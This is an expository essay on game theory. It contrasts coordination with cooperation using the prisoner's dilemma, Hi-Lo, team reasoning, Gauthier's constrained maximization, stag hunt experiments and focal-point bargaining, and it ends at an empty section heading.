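Once a driver expects oncoming cars to keep left, her wish to stay alive explains why she keeps left too. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player's expectation about her partner can't explain cooperation in this way, because defecting gives her a higher payoff whatever the partner does. Her cooperation needs another explanation, such as kindness, a rule she follows or fear of later retaliation. Biologists face the same puzzle. Dafoe and colleagues mention that multicellular life depends on restraint by single cells, and that in 2005 the magazine *Science* listed the evolution of cooperative behaviour among the top 25 questions facing science. A definition of cooperation that also covers drivers who keep left seems to leave out what made the question difficult, which is the incentive to defect.

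But the driver's behaviour is easy to explain only once we assume that she expects others to keep left. Ann and Ben had no temptation to resist, yet they still could not work out where to meet by best-reply reasoning. Coordination therefore needs a special explanation too, although one that concerns beliefs instead of motives. The argument for the narrow definition works better as a claim about motives alone. Passing up a gain is evidence of someone's character, which is useful to know before lending them money, whereas keeping left shows only that a driver wants to avoid a crash.

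Another argument for the narrow definition is that the two problems need different remedies in practice. The couple lost in the store could agree on a meeting place with one text message, and nobody would need to check that they both went there. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, a promise to cooperate achieves nothing by itself. Dafoe and colleagues suggest a conditional commitment, in which one player credibly commits to cooperate if and only if the partner does. The partner then chooses between a payoff of 3 for each of them and 1 for each, and will cooperate. People who confuse the two problems may set up monitoring they don't need or rely on communication alone when it isn't enough.

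This is a good reason to distinguish the problems, but it does not require a narrow definition of "cooperation". Snidal found that coordination and the prisoner's dilemma have different consequences for how stable and adaptable international institutions are, but he called both problems of cooperation. Dafoe and colleagues also treat all of these as cooperation problems, then ask what the group lacks. Carla and Dev lack understanding, the couple in the store lack communication, and the prisoner's dilemma players lack a way to make commitments. A group may also lack institutions, such as laws and norms.

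### Sofas, friends and fines

Two people carry a sofa upstairs. Both want it there, neither can move it alone, and it falls if either lets go. Neither can gain by letting go, so by the narrow definition they are not cooperating. This is awkward, because carrying something heavy together is one of the first examples of cooperation most people would think of.

A defender of the narrow definition can reply that technical terms often depart from everyday speech. The defender can also look for a temptation that the description leaves out, such as each carrier's chance to secretly take less of the weight. Suppose having the sofa upstairs is worth 10 to each carrier, and the effort of carrying half the weight subtracts 3, so each gets 7 if both do their share. If one slacks, the effort subtracts 1 for that person and 5 for the other, for payoffs of 9 and 5. If both slack, the sofa falls and each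 gets minus 1. A carrier whose partner is doing a fair share gains 2 by slacking, so there is a temptation to defect, and carriers who resist it are cooperating even under the narrow definition.

The problem with this defense is that it makes the label depend on payoffs nobody can see. Suppose a second pair carry an identical sofa up identical stairs in the same way, but they enjoy the exercise and would hate to slack. They would not count as cooperating. Similarly, in Tyran's game, raising the payoff for defecting on a cooperator from 1.9 to 2.1 can change what we call it when both players choose B.

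Requiring a temptation to defect is even harder to justify when players care about each other. Suppose the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma are in pounds, and each player cares about the other's money as much as their own. Each player then wants the largest total, so mutual cooperation is worth 6 to each of them and defecting on a cooperator is worth only 5, which removes the temptation. In game theory, payoffs are supposed to represent everything a player wants. If they do, and cooperation requires temptation, two selfish players who somehow resist it would be cooperating, while two players who care about each other would not.

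Economists can avoid this result in the laboratory by measuring temptation in the money on offer instead of in what people want overall. The kind players then face a temptation of £2 and cooperate by resisting it. Outside the laboratory, there is often no agreed unit. Hidden payoffs are a problem for the broad definition too, since an outcome is Pareto-superior only if nobody prefers the alternative. If one of the carriers secretly wanted the sofa to stay downstairs, getting it upstairs would not be a joint gain. Plenty of ordinary concepts also depend on hidden facts, such as resisting a bribe, which an official can do only if someone offered one.

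The objection from institutions is harder to answer. If defecting in the standard prisoner's dilemma carries a fine of 3, a player whose partner cooperates gets 3 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. A player whose partner defects gets 0 by cooperating and minus 2 by defecting. Cooperating gives the higher payoff in both cases, so there is no longer a temptation to defect, and under the narrow definition the players' choices no longer count as cooperation. By that definition, a country that built reliable courts would have less cooperation than before, even if far more people kept their contracts.

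One possible reply is that people who act under threat of a fine are complying, not cooperating. They may have cooperated earlier by setting up the system of fines, when each could have left that to the others. This is a reasonable description of someone who pays taxes only to stay out of prison. But the reply fits poorly with a conjecture by Fearon, which Dafoe and colleagues report, that designing institutions to "change the game" is the harder and more important kind of cooperation problem. Under the narrow definition, members of a very successful institution would have no further opportunity to cooperate.

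### Strangers, gardeners and muggers

The broad definition has the opposite weakness, since it includes people who hardly seem to be doing anything together. Drivers who all keep to the left count as cooperating because the result is Pareto-superior to one in which they all crash. But most of them will never meet, and each is trying to reach her own destination, so following one of Lewis's conventions seems very different from carrying a sofa with someone.

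Salomone-Sehr accepts a similar case as cooperation, in which commuters steer around one another in a crowded underground station. In his view, they cooperate if nobody undermines anyone else's agency, because their movements interlock in the service of a common purpose, which is to share the space without collisions. He notes that station staff might thank them for their cooperation, but this is weak evidence, since officials also say this to people who are merely complying with a bag search. Bratman denies that his pavement walkers, who behave much like these commuters, are acting together in the sense that interests him.

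Brennan and Sayre-McCord (2018) give a harder case in *On 'cooperation'*. Two neighbours on an English country road each keep a beautiful garden, for pleasure and to raise the value of their house. Each garden also happens to raise the value of the house next door. In the corresponding game, both players get 3 if both choose the better action, 2 if only one does and 1 if neither does. Each should choose the better action whatever the other does, so neither has to think about the neighbour.

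The gardeners are cooperating according to the footnote in Dafoe and colleagues, since 3 each is Pareto-superior to 1 each. Their main definition gives a better answer because it applies only where agents cannot easily improve their joint welfare, and the gardeners improve theirs without trying. Keohane would call this harmony. Brennan and Sayre-McCord call it positive interdependence and doubt that it should be called cooperation. They distinguish it from two stronger notions, one in which the participants also coordinate to some extent in producing the benefit, and another in which the prospect of benefiting each other motivates people to act. Even rival gardeners who each wished the other's roses would die could raise the value of each other's houses.

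This distinction matters for the division of labour. Adam Smith wrote that people in a civilised society constantly need "the cooperation and assistance of great multitudes", most of them strangers who pursue their own interests through trade. Brennan and Sayre-McCord ask in what sense these people cooperate if they do not know or care about one another, or even recognise one another's existence.

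Coercion is a bigger problem for the footnote's broad definition, which counts a mugging as cooperation. If the victim hands over the wallet, both people are better off than if the mugger had fired, because the victim survives and the mugger avoids committing murder. Salomone-Sehr similarly argues that an exploitative job can benefit everyone involved, since the workers may be better off than the unemployed and their employer gains too. He therefore requires that no participant undermine another's agency, for instance by coercion or exploitation. A supporter of the broad definition could instead compare the outcome with what would have happened if the two parties had never met. This would exclude the mugging but not the exploitative job, because the workers would be worse off without it.

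### Four cases

The table applies the three kinds of definition to the same cases. The sofa carriers in it are the pair with no temptation to slack, and "intention-based" refers mainly to the accounts of Bratman and Gilbert.

| Case | Broad | Narrow | Intention-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people carry a sofa that both want upstairs | Yes | No | Yes |
| Strangers drive on the left | Yes | No | No |
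| A couple lost in a store find each other at the lost-and-found counter | Yes | No | Probably |
| Two partners in a prisoner's dilemma both cooperate | Yes | Yes | Only if they intend it together |

The couple in the store meet most of Bratman's conditions. Each intends that they find each other, partly through the other's efforts, and knows that the other intends the same. They cannot respond to each other while apart, which is why the table has "probably". Gilbert could add that they were already committed to shopping together, so either of them could complain if the other gave up and went home.

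The prisoner's dilemma partners show that people can resist temptation without acting together. Suppose two strangers sit at computers in separate rooms, and each cooperates because of a private rule never to take advantage of anyone. This counts as cooperation under both definitions based on payoffs. But neither stranger intends to do anything jointly with the other, and each would have made the same choice against a partner who defected. If they had met beforehand, promised to cooperate and kept their word because they had a joint plan, their choices would count as cooperation under all three definitions.

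Defining cooperation by intentions fits what most people would probably say about the sofa and the drivers, while neither of the other definitions fits both. It gives stranger results for large organisations. Salomone-Sehr describes an assembly-line worker who does the job well but does not care about the firm's profits or know how the work fits into the finished product. The director makes every decision alone, so the firm has no collective intention either. Salomone-Sehr argues that the workers still cooperate, because the supervisor's instructions make their tasks serve a single project. If he is right, people can cooperate on a plan that only one of them has in mind.

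A further difficulty is that biologists routinely describe genes and cells as cooperating, although neither has intentions. Brennan and Sayre-McCord would give up that usage. They argue that two species in symbiosis benefit each other, but that calling this cooperation risks projecting human psychology onto them. The narrow definition avoids this difficulty for cells, because a cell that multiplies at the body's expense can count as defecting without wanting anything.

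## Can one kind of reasoning solve both problems?

In Hi-Lo, Ann and Ben get 2 each if both choose High, 1 each if both choose Low, and nothing if they choose differently. *Theories of Team Agency* (Gold and Sugden, 2007) reports that the overwhelming majority of people choose High when experimenters give the options neutral names. But the usual assumptions of game theory, that both players are rational and that this is common knowledge, don't imply that Ann should choose High. They imply only that she should choose High if she expects Ben to choose High, and Low if she expects him to choose Low. *Team Reasoning* (Karpus and Gold) mentions a further equilibrium in which each player chooses Low with probability 2/3. High and Low then both have an expected payoff of 2/3, so neither player has a reason to change.

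Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, explain the flaw in one argument for choosing High. The argument is that Ann has no idea what Ben will do, so she should treat his two choices as equally likely, which gives High an expected payoff of 1 and Low only 1/2. If this were sound, Ben could use it too and would certainly choose High, so Ann would be wrong to think him equally likely to choose Low. The argument does work for someone who reasons in levels and assumes a partner who picks at random, but it would be odd if only imperfect reasoners could justify choosing High.

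Kindness doesn't help either, because Ann and Ben get the same payoff in every cell of the table. The numbers stay the same however much weight she gives to his payoff. The philosopher David Hodgson, who noticed the puzzle in 1967, used it against act-utilitarianism, the view that each person should do whatever has the best consequences overall. Two perfect act-utilitarians could both choose Low, each correctly believing that switching to High alone would make things worse.

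### Asking what we should do

Sugden's *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation* turns Hodgson's puzzle into a problem about football. One player must pass left or right while a team-mate runs left or right to meet the ball. They have a 10 per cent chance of scoring if both choose left, 11 per cent if both choose right, and none otherwise. Before the match, their coach tells them both to choose right. The passer asks why, since right is a good choice for him only if his team-mate chooses it too. The coach has explained what they should do together, but the passer wants to know what he should do given what he expects of his team-mate.

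Team reasoning starts from the coach's question. Hodgson's work contains the basic idea, and Sugden and the economist Michael Bacharach later developed it into theories of how people play games. Gold and Sugden set the reasoning out as explicit steps, which for Ann come to this:

1. She and Ben are the members of a group.
2. It is common knowledge between them that both think of the pair as a single agent with a single aim.
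3. It is common knowledge that both want the pair to do as well as possible by some measure.
4. It is common knowledge that one combination of choices does better by that measure than any other.

Ann concludes that she should do her part in the combination of choices that is best for her and Ben together. In Hi-Lo, the obvious measure of what is best is the payoff they both receive, which is highest when both choose High, so she chooses High. She doesn't have to predict Ben's choice first and then find the best reply to it.

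The same steps lead to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the measure is the average of the two payoffs. With the earlier payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the average is 3 if both cooperate, 2.5 if only one does and 1 if neither does. Ann should therefore cooperate.

Many game theorists reject this conclusion. Ken Binmore called such reasoning "a wrong analysis of the wrong game". If the payoffs already include everything Ann cares about, she should defect whatever Ben does. Gold and Sugden reply that the payoffs describe what Ann wants when she thinks of herself as a separate agent, and that she may want something else when she thinks as a member of the pair. Their reply is coherent, but it means that team reasoning requires Ann to choose against her own payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, which it never does in Hi-Lo.

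Binmore would explain cooperation by putting concern for the other player into the payoffs. Gold and Sugden show that this can leave a coordination problem. They use a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 10, 8, 6 and 0 in place of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Suppose each player, still reasoning as an individual, wants the highest average payoff. Each player's payoff is then 8 if both cooperate, 6 if both defect and 5 if they choose differently. Cooperating is now the best reply to a cooperator, but defecting is still the best reply to a defector, so the game has become a variant of Hi-Lo.

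### How many team reasoners are enough?

Bacharach thought that whether people reason as a team depends on how they see the situation. He compared the prisoner's dilemma to the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit. A player might compare mutual cooperation with mutual defection and see a shared problem, or notice that her partner could double-cross her and see a separate problem for each of them. In Hi-Lo, neither player can gain by double-crossing the other, so Bacharach expected it to prompt team reasoning more reliably.

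He therefore asked what a team reasoner should do if her partner may not be one. Let ω (omega) be the probability that any given player reasons as a team member, and suppose that everyone else defects. If team reasoners follow the rule "cooperate", both players cooperate with probability ω², exactly one does with probability 2ω(1 − ω), and neither does with probability (1 − ω)². In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the expected average payoff is

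3ω² + 2.5 × 2ω(1 − ω) + 1 × (1 − ω)² = 1 + 3ω − ω².

This is more than 1, the payoff from mutual defection, whenever ω is above zero. With Gold and Sugden's payoffs, the same calculation gives 6 − 2ω + 4ω², which is more than the 6 from mutual defection only if ω is above one half.

| Chance that a player is a team reasoner | Payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 | Payoffs 10, 8, 6, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.29 | 5.84 |
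| 0.5 | 2.25 | 6.00 |
| 0.9 | 2.89 | 7.44 |
| Both players always defect | 1.00 | 6.00 |

The games differ in the pair's average payoff when one player exploits the other. In the 5, 3, 1, 0 game that average is 2.5, which is better than mutual defection, so a failed attempt to cooperate still helps the pair. In the other game it is 5, which is worse than mutual defection, and cooperating makes sense only if enough others are likely to cooperate.

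In the 5, 3, 1, 0 game, if ω is 0.1, Ann can expect 0.3 from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting. In Bacharach's theory she still cooperates, because this raises Ben's expected payoff from 0.9 to 4.8. Sugden's version of team reasoning rules this out, since his players join in only if they have assurance that the others will too, and only if everyone stands to gain. His team reasoners would choose High together, but they would not cooperate with someone they knew would probably defect.

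Bacharach claimed only that cooperating is rational if Ann sees the game as a problem for the pair, not that she ought to see it that way. Gold and Colman consider whether rationality could require people to identify with a group, and think the difficulties probably can't be overcome. They think morality is a more promising basis for such a requirement. If they are right, we can't use team reasoning to show a determined individualist that she is making a mistake by defecting.

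Team reasoners also need a measure of how well the group is doing. In Hi-Lo they can use the players' shared ranking of the outcomes. In a mixed-motive game they must decide how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. Suppose the temptation payoff in the 5, 3, 1, 0 game rises from 5 to 7. The pair then gets a total of 7 if one player exploits the other and only 6 if both cooperate. A pair that wants the largest total would want exactly one player to defect, but team reasoning doesn't determine which one, so the players face a coordination problem again. Larger groups may not have a consistent ranking of outcomes. *Cooperation, psychological game theory, and limitations of rationality in social interaction* (Colman, 2003) gives the example of three people who rank three options so that majorities prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x.

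### Gauthier's division of labour

The philosopher David Gauthier thought that coordination and cooperation call for different kinds of rationality. In his 1975 paper "Coordination", he argued that ordinary individual rationality can handle Hi-Lo with one extra principle. The principle is that each player should do their part in a payoff-dominant equilibrium, meaning one that gives everyone a higher payoff than any other equilibrium.

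Gauthier extended this principle to games in which no equilibrium gives higher payoffs than the others. In his example, a traveller in 1910 is going from Leicester to London, where a friend has promised to meet her train. They realise too late that two trains arrive at the same time, at different stations. The Midland line carries more passengers, which makes its train the focal point. Gauthier denied that rational players could use this fact directly, because it makes no difference to their payoffs. But they could redescribe their options as "seek the prominent train" and "ignore prominence and pick at random". If meeting is worth 5 to each, both seeking the prominent train gives them 5 each, and any other combination gives them an expected 2.5 each. One equilibrium now gives higher payoffs than the other, so the principle applies.

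Gauthier's proposal for the prisoner's dilemma in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) was much less orthodox. A "straightforward maximizer" always chooses whatever benefits her most given what she expects others to do. A "constrained maximizer" does her part in the joint plan the players would have agreed on if they could have bargained and made binding contracts, provided she is assured that the others will do theirs. Gauthier argued that a rational person would choose to have this second disposition, even though it sometimes leads her to pass up a gain.

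Gauthier's argument requires that people can tell what others are like. Suppose half the population are constrained maximizers, and everyone plays the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 against random partners. If they can recognise each other perfectly, constrained maximizers get 3 from one another and 1 from everyone else, for an average of 2. Straightforward maximizers always get 1. If nobody can tell the types apart and constrained maximizers cooperate with everyone, they average 1.5 while straightforward maximizers average 3. Gauthier thought people's dispositions were "translucent", so that others could judge them better than by guessing, though not perfectly. He also conceded that constrained maximization would not benefit someone if hardly anyone else practised it.

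### Should the division go?

Sugden thinks it would serve Gauthier's insights better to drop this division and apply constrained maximization to coordination as well. He argues that Gauthier's extra principle describes what the players should do together, so it is not really a principle of individual rationality. Ann can use it by herself only if she expects Ben to follow it, and individual rationality gives her no reason to expect that. Gauthier assumed, in effect, that every player accepts an authoritative book of rational advice. But someone could write a book that recommended Low in Hi-Lo, and players who all trusted it would have no reason to disobey.

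Gauthier also held, roughly, that players should switch to cooperative reasoning when individual reasoning fails to secure gains they could achieve together. Hi-Lo is such a case if individual reasoning doesn't reliably lead to High, and the players would clearly have agreed on High if they could have bargained. Constrained maximization then becomes a kind of team reasoning that uses a hypothetical bargain instead of a single measure of the group's success.

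Sugden finds a further parallel in how Schelling and Gauthier defend their advice. Schelling recommends choosing focal points because doing so works for each person given how others behave, works better as more people do it, and leaves everyone better off if all do it. Gauthier defends constrained maximization on the same grounds. The parallel is real, but it doesn't extend to the moment of choice. Knowing that Ben will do his part gives Ann a reason to go to the prominent station, but not to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Gauthier can show that a cooperative disposition benefits a person if others can recognize it, but Schelling's argument doesn't require such recognition.

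Janssen (2003), in *Coordination and Cooperation*, had already given this difference as his reason for treating the two problems separately. He argued that explaining cooperation in a one-off prisoner's dilemma requires abandoning individual rationality, while explaining coordination only requires adding to it. He wanted a theory whose predictions people would have an interest in fulfilling once they understood them. The prediction that both players will choose High meets this standard, but the prediction that both will cooperate does not, because "smart students" see no reason to go along with it. Janssen still considered the failure to explain coordination more serious for game theory.

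Janssen also tried to justify coordination without team reasoning. In his account, each player privately draws up a plan that covers both players' choices and what each expects of the other. Every choice in the plan must be a best reply to those expectations, and players must prefer a plan that is better for both. In Hi-Lo only one plan meets both requirements, so both players will draw up the same plan and choose High.

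Colman, whose article had prompted Janssen's comment, agreed that coordination and cooperation are separate problems. But he argued that Janssen still relied on collective reasoning, because requiring players to prefer the plan that is better for both amounts to the principle of payoff dominance. Colman seems right, since a player who ranks plans by what both players will get is already reasoning as part of a team. Still, Janssen's distinction doesn't depend on how the players come to expect High. Once each expects the other to choose it, individual rationality is enough for both to choose it.

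### What the experiments found

Watching people play Hi-Lo can't show whether they reason as a team, because every serious theory predicts that they will choose High. The Amsterdam and Nottingham experiments avoided this problem by using lists of cities, but their results supported different theories. Other experimenters have used games in which different ways of reasoning lead to different choices.

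In 2008, Colman, Pulford and Rose published the first experiment designed specifically to test team reasoning. They used five games with three options per player, each with one equilibrium and another outcome that was better for both players. In all five, a majority chose the option that led towards the better outcome. Since that outcome was not an equilibrium, at least one player could have gained by changing only their own choice, which makes these games more like the prisoner's dilemma than like Hi-Lo. The result counts against the standard prediction that players will choose the equilibrium, but people might have made these choices for reasons other than team reasoning.

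In two experiments reported in 2014, Colman, Pulford and Lawrence tested several theories against one another. Most of their games were asymmetric, and none had an outcome that was plainly best for both players. The most successful theory, especially when each player had four options, was that people choose the best reply to a partner who hasn't thought about the game. Team reasoning also helped to explain choices in both the four-option and three-option games.

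Team reasoning did better in a 2017 study of the centipede game by Pulford, Colman, Lawrence and Krockow. In this game, two players take turns choosing whether to continue or stop. Continuing increases the total payoff, but each player does better by stopping just before the other would. According to standard theory, the first player should stop at once. The experimenters tested six explanations of why people continue, using four versions of the game and a fifth in which players chose their whole strategy in advance. Only team reasoning and fuzzy-trace theory fitted the results. Fuzzy-trace theory holds that people decide by the gist of a situation instead of its exact numbers.

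David Butler tested Bacharach's calculation in 2012. One experiment used 25 assorted games with two options per player, and the other used 20 prisoner's dilemmas and 20 games of chicken. The choices were broadly consistent with team reasoning. But when Butler worked out the value of ω at which cooperating becomes worthwhile in each game, these values did not predict how many people would cooperate. People may still ask what would be best for the pair, but there is little sign that they weigh the probabilities as Bacharach's theory requires.

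The theory also has to explain why nearly everyone chooses High, while only 40 to 50 per cent of people typically cooperate in anonymous, one-off prisoner's dilemmas played for money. Bacharach answers that the possibility of a double-cross makes fewer people see the prisoner's dilemma as a shared problem. This is plausible, but it makes the temptation to defect part of the explanation again, because that temptation affects whether people use the reasoning that may solve both problems.

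### From shared reasoning to a shared concept

Gold and Sugden say Hi-Lo poses a cooperation problem as well as a coordination problem, because both players gain if they choose High instead of Low. Gold and Colman go further, calling coordination on High "clearly a form of cooperation". Team reasoning gives this usage some support. A person who chooses High and a person who cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma may each be doing their part in a plan for their pair, so it would be strange to say that only one of them is cooperating.

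But this supports a concept based on how people think, which is closer to the intention-based definitions than to the broad one. Two players who reach High because each assumes the other is choosing at random get the same payoffs as two team reasoners, so on the broad definition they have cooperated just as much. The two strangers in separate rooms, who each cooperated because of a private rule, were not reasoning as a team either.

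The temptation to defect still matters even if players can reason as a team. Suppose two team reasoners have settled on the best joint plan, and one of them then asks what is best for her alone. In Hi-Lo she will still choose High, because she expects her partner to, but in the prisoner's dilemma she will defect.

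## Where do the stag hunt and the battle of the sexes belong?

Suppose Ann and Ben have reasoned as a team and settled on hunting stag, and Ann then asks what is best for her alone. The answer depends on how far she trusts Ben. If q is the probability that he hunts stag, her expected payoffs are:

Stag: 4q

Hare: 3q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + q

Hunting stag therefore does at least as well as hunting hare only if q is at least 2/3. If Ann thinks Ben is 60 per cent likely to hunt stag, she expects 2.4 from stag and 2.6 from hare. She will hunt hare, even though she likes a shared stag best and thinks Ben will probably hunt stag. Ben can reason the same way about her. Neither could gain by deserting a partner who hunts stag, so greed gives them no reason to hunt hare, but fear that the other will not hunt stag can be enough to keep them from the best outcome.

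How much trust Ann needs depends on T, the payoff for hunting hare while the partner hunts stag. If T rises from 3 to 3.5, she must be 80 per cent sure that Ben will hunt stag, and at 3.9 about 95 per cent sure. At 5, hunting hare has an expected payoff of 2 + 3q, which is more than 4q however likely Ben is to hunt stag, so the game has become a prisoner's dilemma. The temptation to defect appears once T passes 4, but hunting stag is already hard to justify at 3.9 because it requires more confidence in a partner than most people have.

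### The better equilibrium and the safer one

The payoff-dominant equilibrium is for both to hunt stag, because it gives each hunter 4 instead of 2. The risk-dominant one is for both to hunt hare, meaning roughly that hare is safer when the other's choice is uncertain. In a symmetric game with two choices, the test is which choice has the higher expected payoff if the partner is equally likely to make either one. Stag has an expected payoff of 2 and hare 2.5. A more general test for two-by-two games is to multiply together what each player would lose by being the only one to switch away from an equilibrium. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. Each hunter would lose 1 by switching from stag and 2 by switching from hare, so the products are 1 and 4, and hare is again risk-dominant.

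In 1988 the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten published a theory of how rational players choose among equilibria. As Crawford explains in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (1991), the theory gave payoff dominance priority over risk dominance, so it selects the stag equilibrium. However, Sefton and Yavaş describe several experiments in which the payoff-dominant equilibrium was not the risk-dominant one, and the players tended to end up in the worse equilibrium.

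### Is a promise to hunt stag worth anything?

The game theorist Robert Aumann doubted that letting the hunters talk first would help. In his version of the game, hunters who both go for stag get 9 each and hunters who both go for hare get 7 each. If they choose differently, the hare hunter gets 8 and the stag hunter gets nothing. Ann has to be more than seven-eighths sure that Ben will go for stag before it is worth the risk.

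Suppose Ben promises to hunt stag. If he means it, he wants Ann to hunt stag too. If he plans to hunt hare, he still wants her to hunt stag, because he will get 8 instead of 7. He would make the same promise either way, so Ann learns nothing from it. Aumann concluded, in a passage quoted in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000), that such an agreement "conveys no information about what the players will do". The argument also applies to the earlier stag hunt, where a hare hunter gets 3 if the partner hunts stag and 2 otherwise.

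But if Ann believes Ben's promise and acts on it, Ben does best to keep it, because he gets 9 instead of 8. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a player whose partner believes her promise does best to break it. Farrell and Rabin accepted Aumann's logic but suspected that talk would produce the efficient outcome anyway, according to an earlier draft of Charness's paper, *Pre-Play Communications and Credibility*.

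Charness tested the question by letting one player in each pair send a message. Messages greatly increased coordination on the efficient outcome when senders wrote them before choosing what to do, but had little effect when receivers knew that the sender had already chosen. This makes sense because a sender who has yet to choose has a reason to keep a promise that the partner believes, while one who has already chosen hare can only use the promise to get the partner to choose stag.

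Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) reached a conclusion closer to Aumann's in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*. Communication moved their players towards the better equilibrium, but how well it worked depended on the payoffs. Agreements were fragile when players strictly preferred that their opponent make a particular choice, as a hare hunter does in Aumann's game. If hunting hare gave a payoff of 2 whatever the partner did, Ben would have no reason to lure Ann into hunting stag, so she could take his promise more seriously. Aumann therefore seems to have found a real weakness in these agreements, though Charness's results show that they can still be useful.

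### Sliding to the worst equilibrium

Trust is harder to come by in a large group, because a single cautious member can spoil the outcome for everyone. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, studied a stag hunt of this kind. Their players were undergraduates at Texas A&M University, in groups of 14 to 16, who could not communicate. In each round every student chose an effort level from 1 to 7. A student received 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times the student's own effort. Some of the resulting payoffs were:

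| Student's effort | Lowest effort is 7 | Lowest effort is 4 | Lowest effort is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $1.30 | $0.70 | $0.10 |
| 4 | – | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| 1 | – | – | $0.70 |

If everyone chooses the same effort, nobody gains by changing alone. Working one step harder costs 10 cents and leaves the group's lowest effort where it was. Working one step less saves 10 cents but loses 20 by reducing that lowest effort. All seven effort levels are therefore equilibria, and everyone prefers the one at 7. The students were not tempted to slack while the rest of the group worked hard.

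Crawford reports that choices nevertheless fell quickly after varying widely in the first round, and within ten rounds 72 per cent of the students had reached the lowest effort, 1. Students in groups that settled there earned 70 cents each per round when they could have earned $1.30.

The experimenters then made effort free, so that choosing 7 carried no risk. Immediately 84 per cent of the students chose 7, and by the fifth round 96 per cent had done so. When the cost of effort returned, 84 per cent dropped to an effort of 1 within five rounds. The students were afraid of what the others might do, and it is hard to argue after these results that they had misunderstood the game or didn't want the larger payoff.

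The same payoffs produced a very different result in pairs. When students kept the same partner from round to round, 90 per cent reached an effort of 7 within seven rounds. When they changed partners every round, their choices showed no clear trend. Fixed partners could try to influence each other's later choices, which explains part of the difference, but choosing 7 is also riskier in a larger group. If everyone chooses either 7 or 1, choosing 7 earns at least as much on average as choosing 1 only when the chance that all the others choose 7 is at least one half. In a pair, the partner therefore has to be at least 50 per cent likely to choose 7, while in a group of 15, each of the 14 others has to be about 95 per cent likely to do so if they choose independently.

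Groups did not slide in this way when their pay depended on the median effort instead of the lowest. Groups of nine nearly always settled on an effort level determined by their first-round median. One nervous member's low effort no longer set the level for everyone, so the first round could serve as a precedent, much as Ann and Ben's first meeting at the station did.

Talking might have helped the larger groups more than Aumann's argument suggests. A student who planned an effort of 1 would get 70 cents whatever the others did, and so would gain nothing by urging them to work harder.

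In 2014 Duguid, Wyman, Tomasello and others compared young children with chimpanzees in a stag hunt. Each player could take a smaller reward alone or give it up for a better one that required a partner. When the smaller reward was worth little and the partners could easily watch each other, pairs of both species got the better one. When the experimenters raised the value of the solo reward and made the partner harder to see, the chimpanzees succeeded less often, but the children still coordinated well by communicating. A player needs more trust in the partner when the solo reward is better, and a blocked view removes one source of that trust. Communication gave the children another source, which suggests that talk can matter in a stag hunt even among children too young to worry about whether it is credible.

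### Agreeing on the terms

In the battle of the sexes, the couple's difficulty is partly about who gives way. Both would rather be together than apart, but when they are together, one gets 2 at the opera and 1 at the boxing, and the other gets the reverse. If both hold out for their favourite, they end up apart and each gets 0. In the equilibrium where they randomise, each goes to their own favourite with probability 2/3. They then meet only four times in nine, and each has an expected payoff of 2/3, which is less than the 1 that either would get by giving in completely.

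Schelling called this kind of problem tacit bargaining, since the players must settle how to share a gain without exchanging offers. He thought focal points could still solve it, because "beggars cannot be choosers about the source of their signal." Rojo Arjona, Sitzia and Zheng (2022), in *Overcoming coordination failure in games with focal points*, illustrate his view with the couple lost in a store. Suppose the wife would rather meet in the travel section and the husband among the sports goods. If the lost-and-found counter is the obvious place to meet, they should both go there, because they share no other signal.

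Schelling tested this with versions of his earlier puzzles. In one, two players, A and B, each named heads or tails and won nothing unless they matched. If both said heads, A got $3 and B got $2. If both said tails, the prizes were reversed. Sixteen of the 22 people in A's position chose heads, and so did 15 of the 22 in B's, so most of the Bs accepted the smaller prize. An A and a B drawn at random would have matched 58 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for two people answering Schelling's original coin question, where nobody had a reason to prefer tails.

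In another puzzle, three players called A, B and C each wrote the three letters in some order. If all three lists matched, the player whose letter came first got $3, the next $2 and the last $1. Nine of the 12 As, 10 of the 12 Bs and 14 of the 16 Cs chose alphabetical order. Most Cs chose it even though it paid them the least, presumably because they thought everyone was unlikely to agree on a different order.

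Later experiments gave the theory less support. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, found that salient labels often led people to make the same choice when payoffs were equal. When the players' payoffs differed even slightly, the labels lost much of their effect and people frequently failed to match. This is surprising, because a few cents should hardly matter to someone who gets nothing if the pair fails to match.

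Reasoning in levels offers an explanation. Suppose a level-0 player leans towards whichever option pays that player more, and uses the label only when the payoffs are equal. Ann gets 10.1 at the station and 10 at the square, while Ben gets the reverse. If both are at level 1, each expects the other to lean towards their own favourite, so Ann goes to the square, Ben goes to the station, and they miss each other. If both are at level 2, each expects the other to make that switch, so Ann goes to the station, Ben goes to the square, and they miss again. Because of the 0.1 difference, both reason from their opposing payoffs instead of going to the obvious place.

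Rojo Arjona and colleagues tried to restore the focal point's effect by making it more obvious. Pairs at the University of East Anglia had to choose the same slice of a pie with one red slice and one to ten white ones. Where interests conflicted, the red slice paid one player more and a particular white slice paid the other more, with payoffs ranging from 10.1 and 10 to 15 and 6. People chose red about 20 per cent more often when the pie had eleven slices than when it had two. The increase was similar with or without conflicting interests, but conflict still made people less likely to choose red.

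Neither levels nor team reasoning, in its usual form, predicts that making an already distinctive label stand out more will make it work better, as it did here. The effect mostly disappeared when some slices offered a more equal division or a larger total than others. In a second experiment, where the same people saw pies of every size, the number of slices no longer mattered, because people chose red more often in almost all the games. Rojo Arjona and colleagues suspect that players who had noticed that the red slice was useful in a large pie applied the same idea to the small ones.

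### Splitting a game in two

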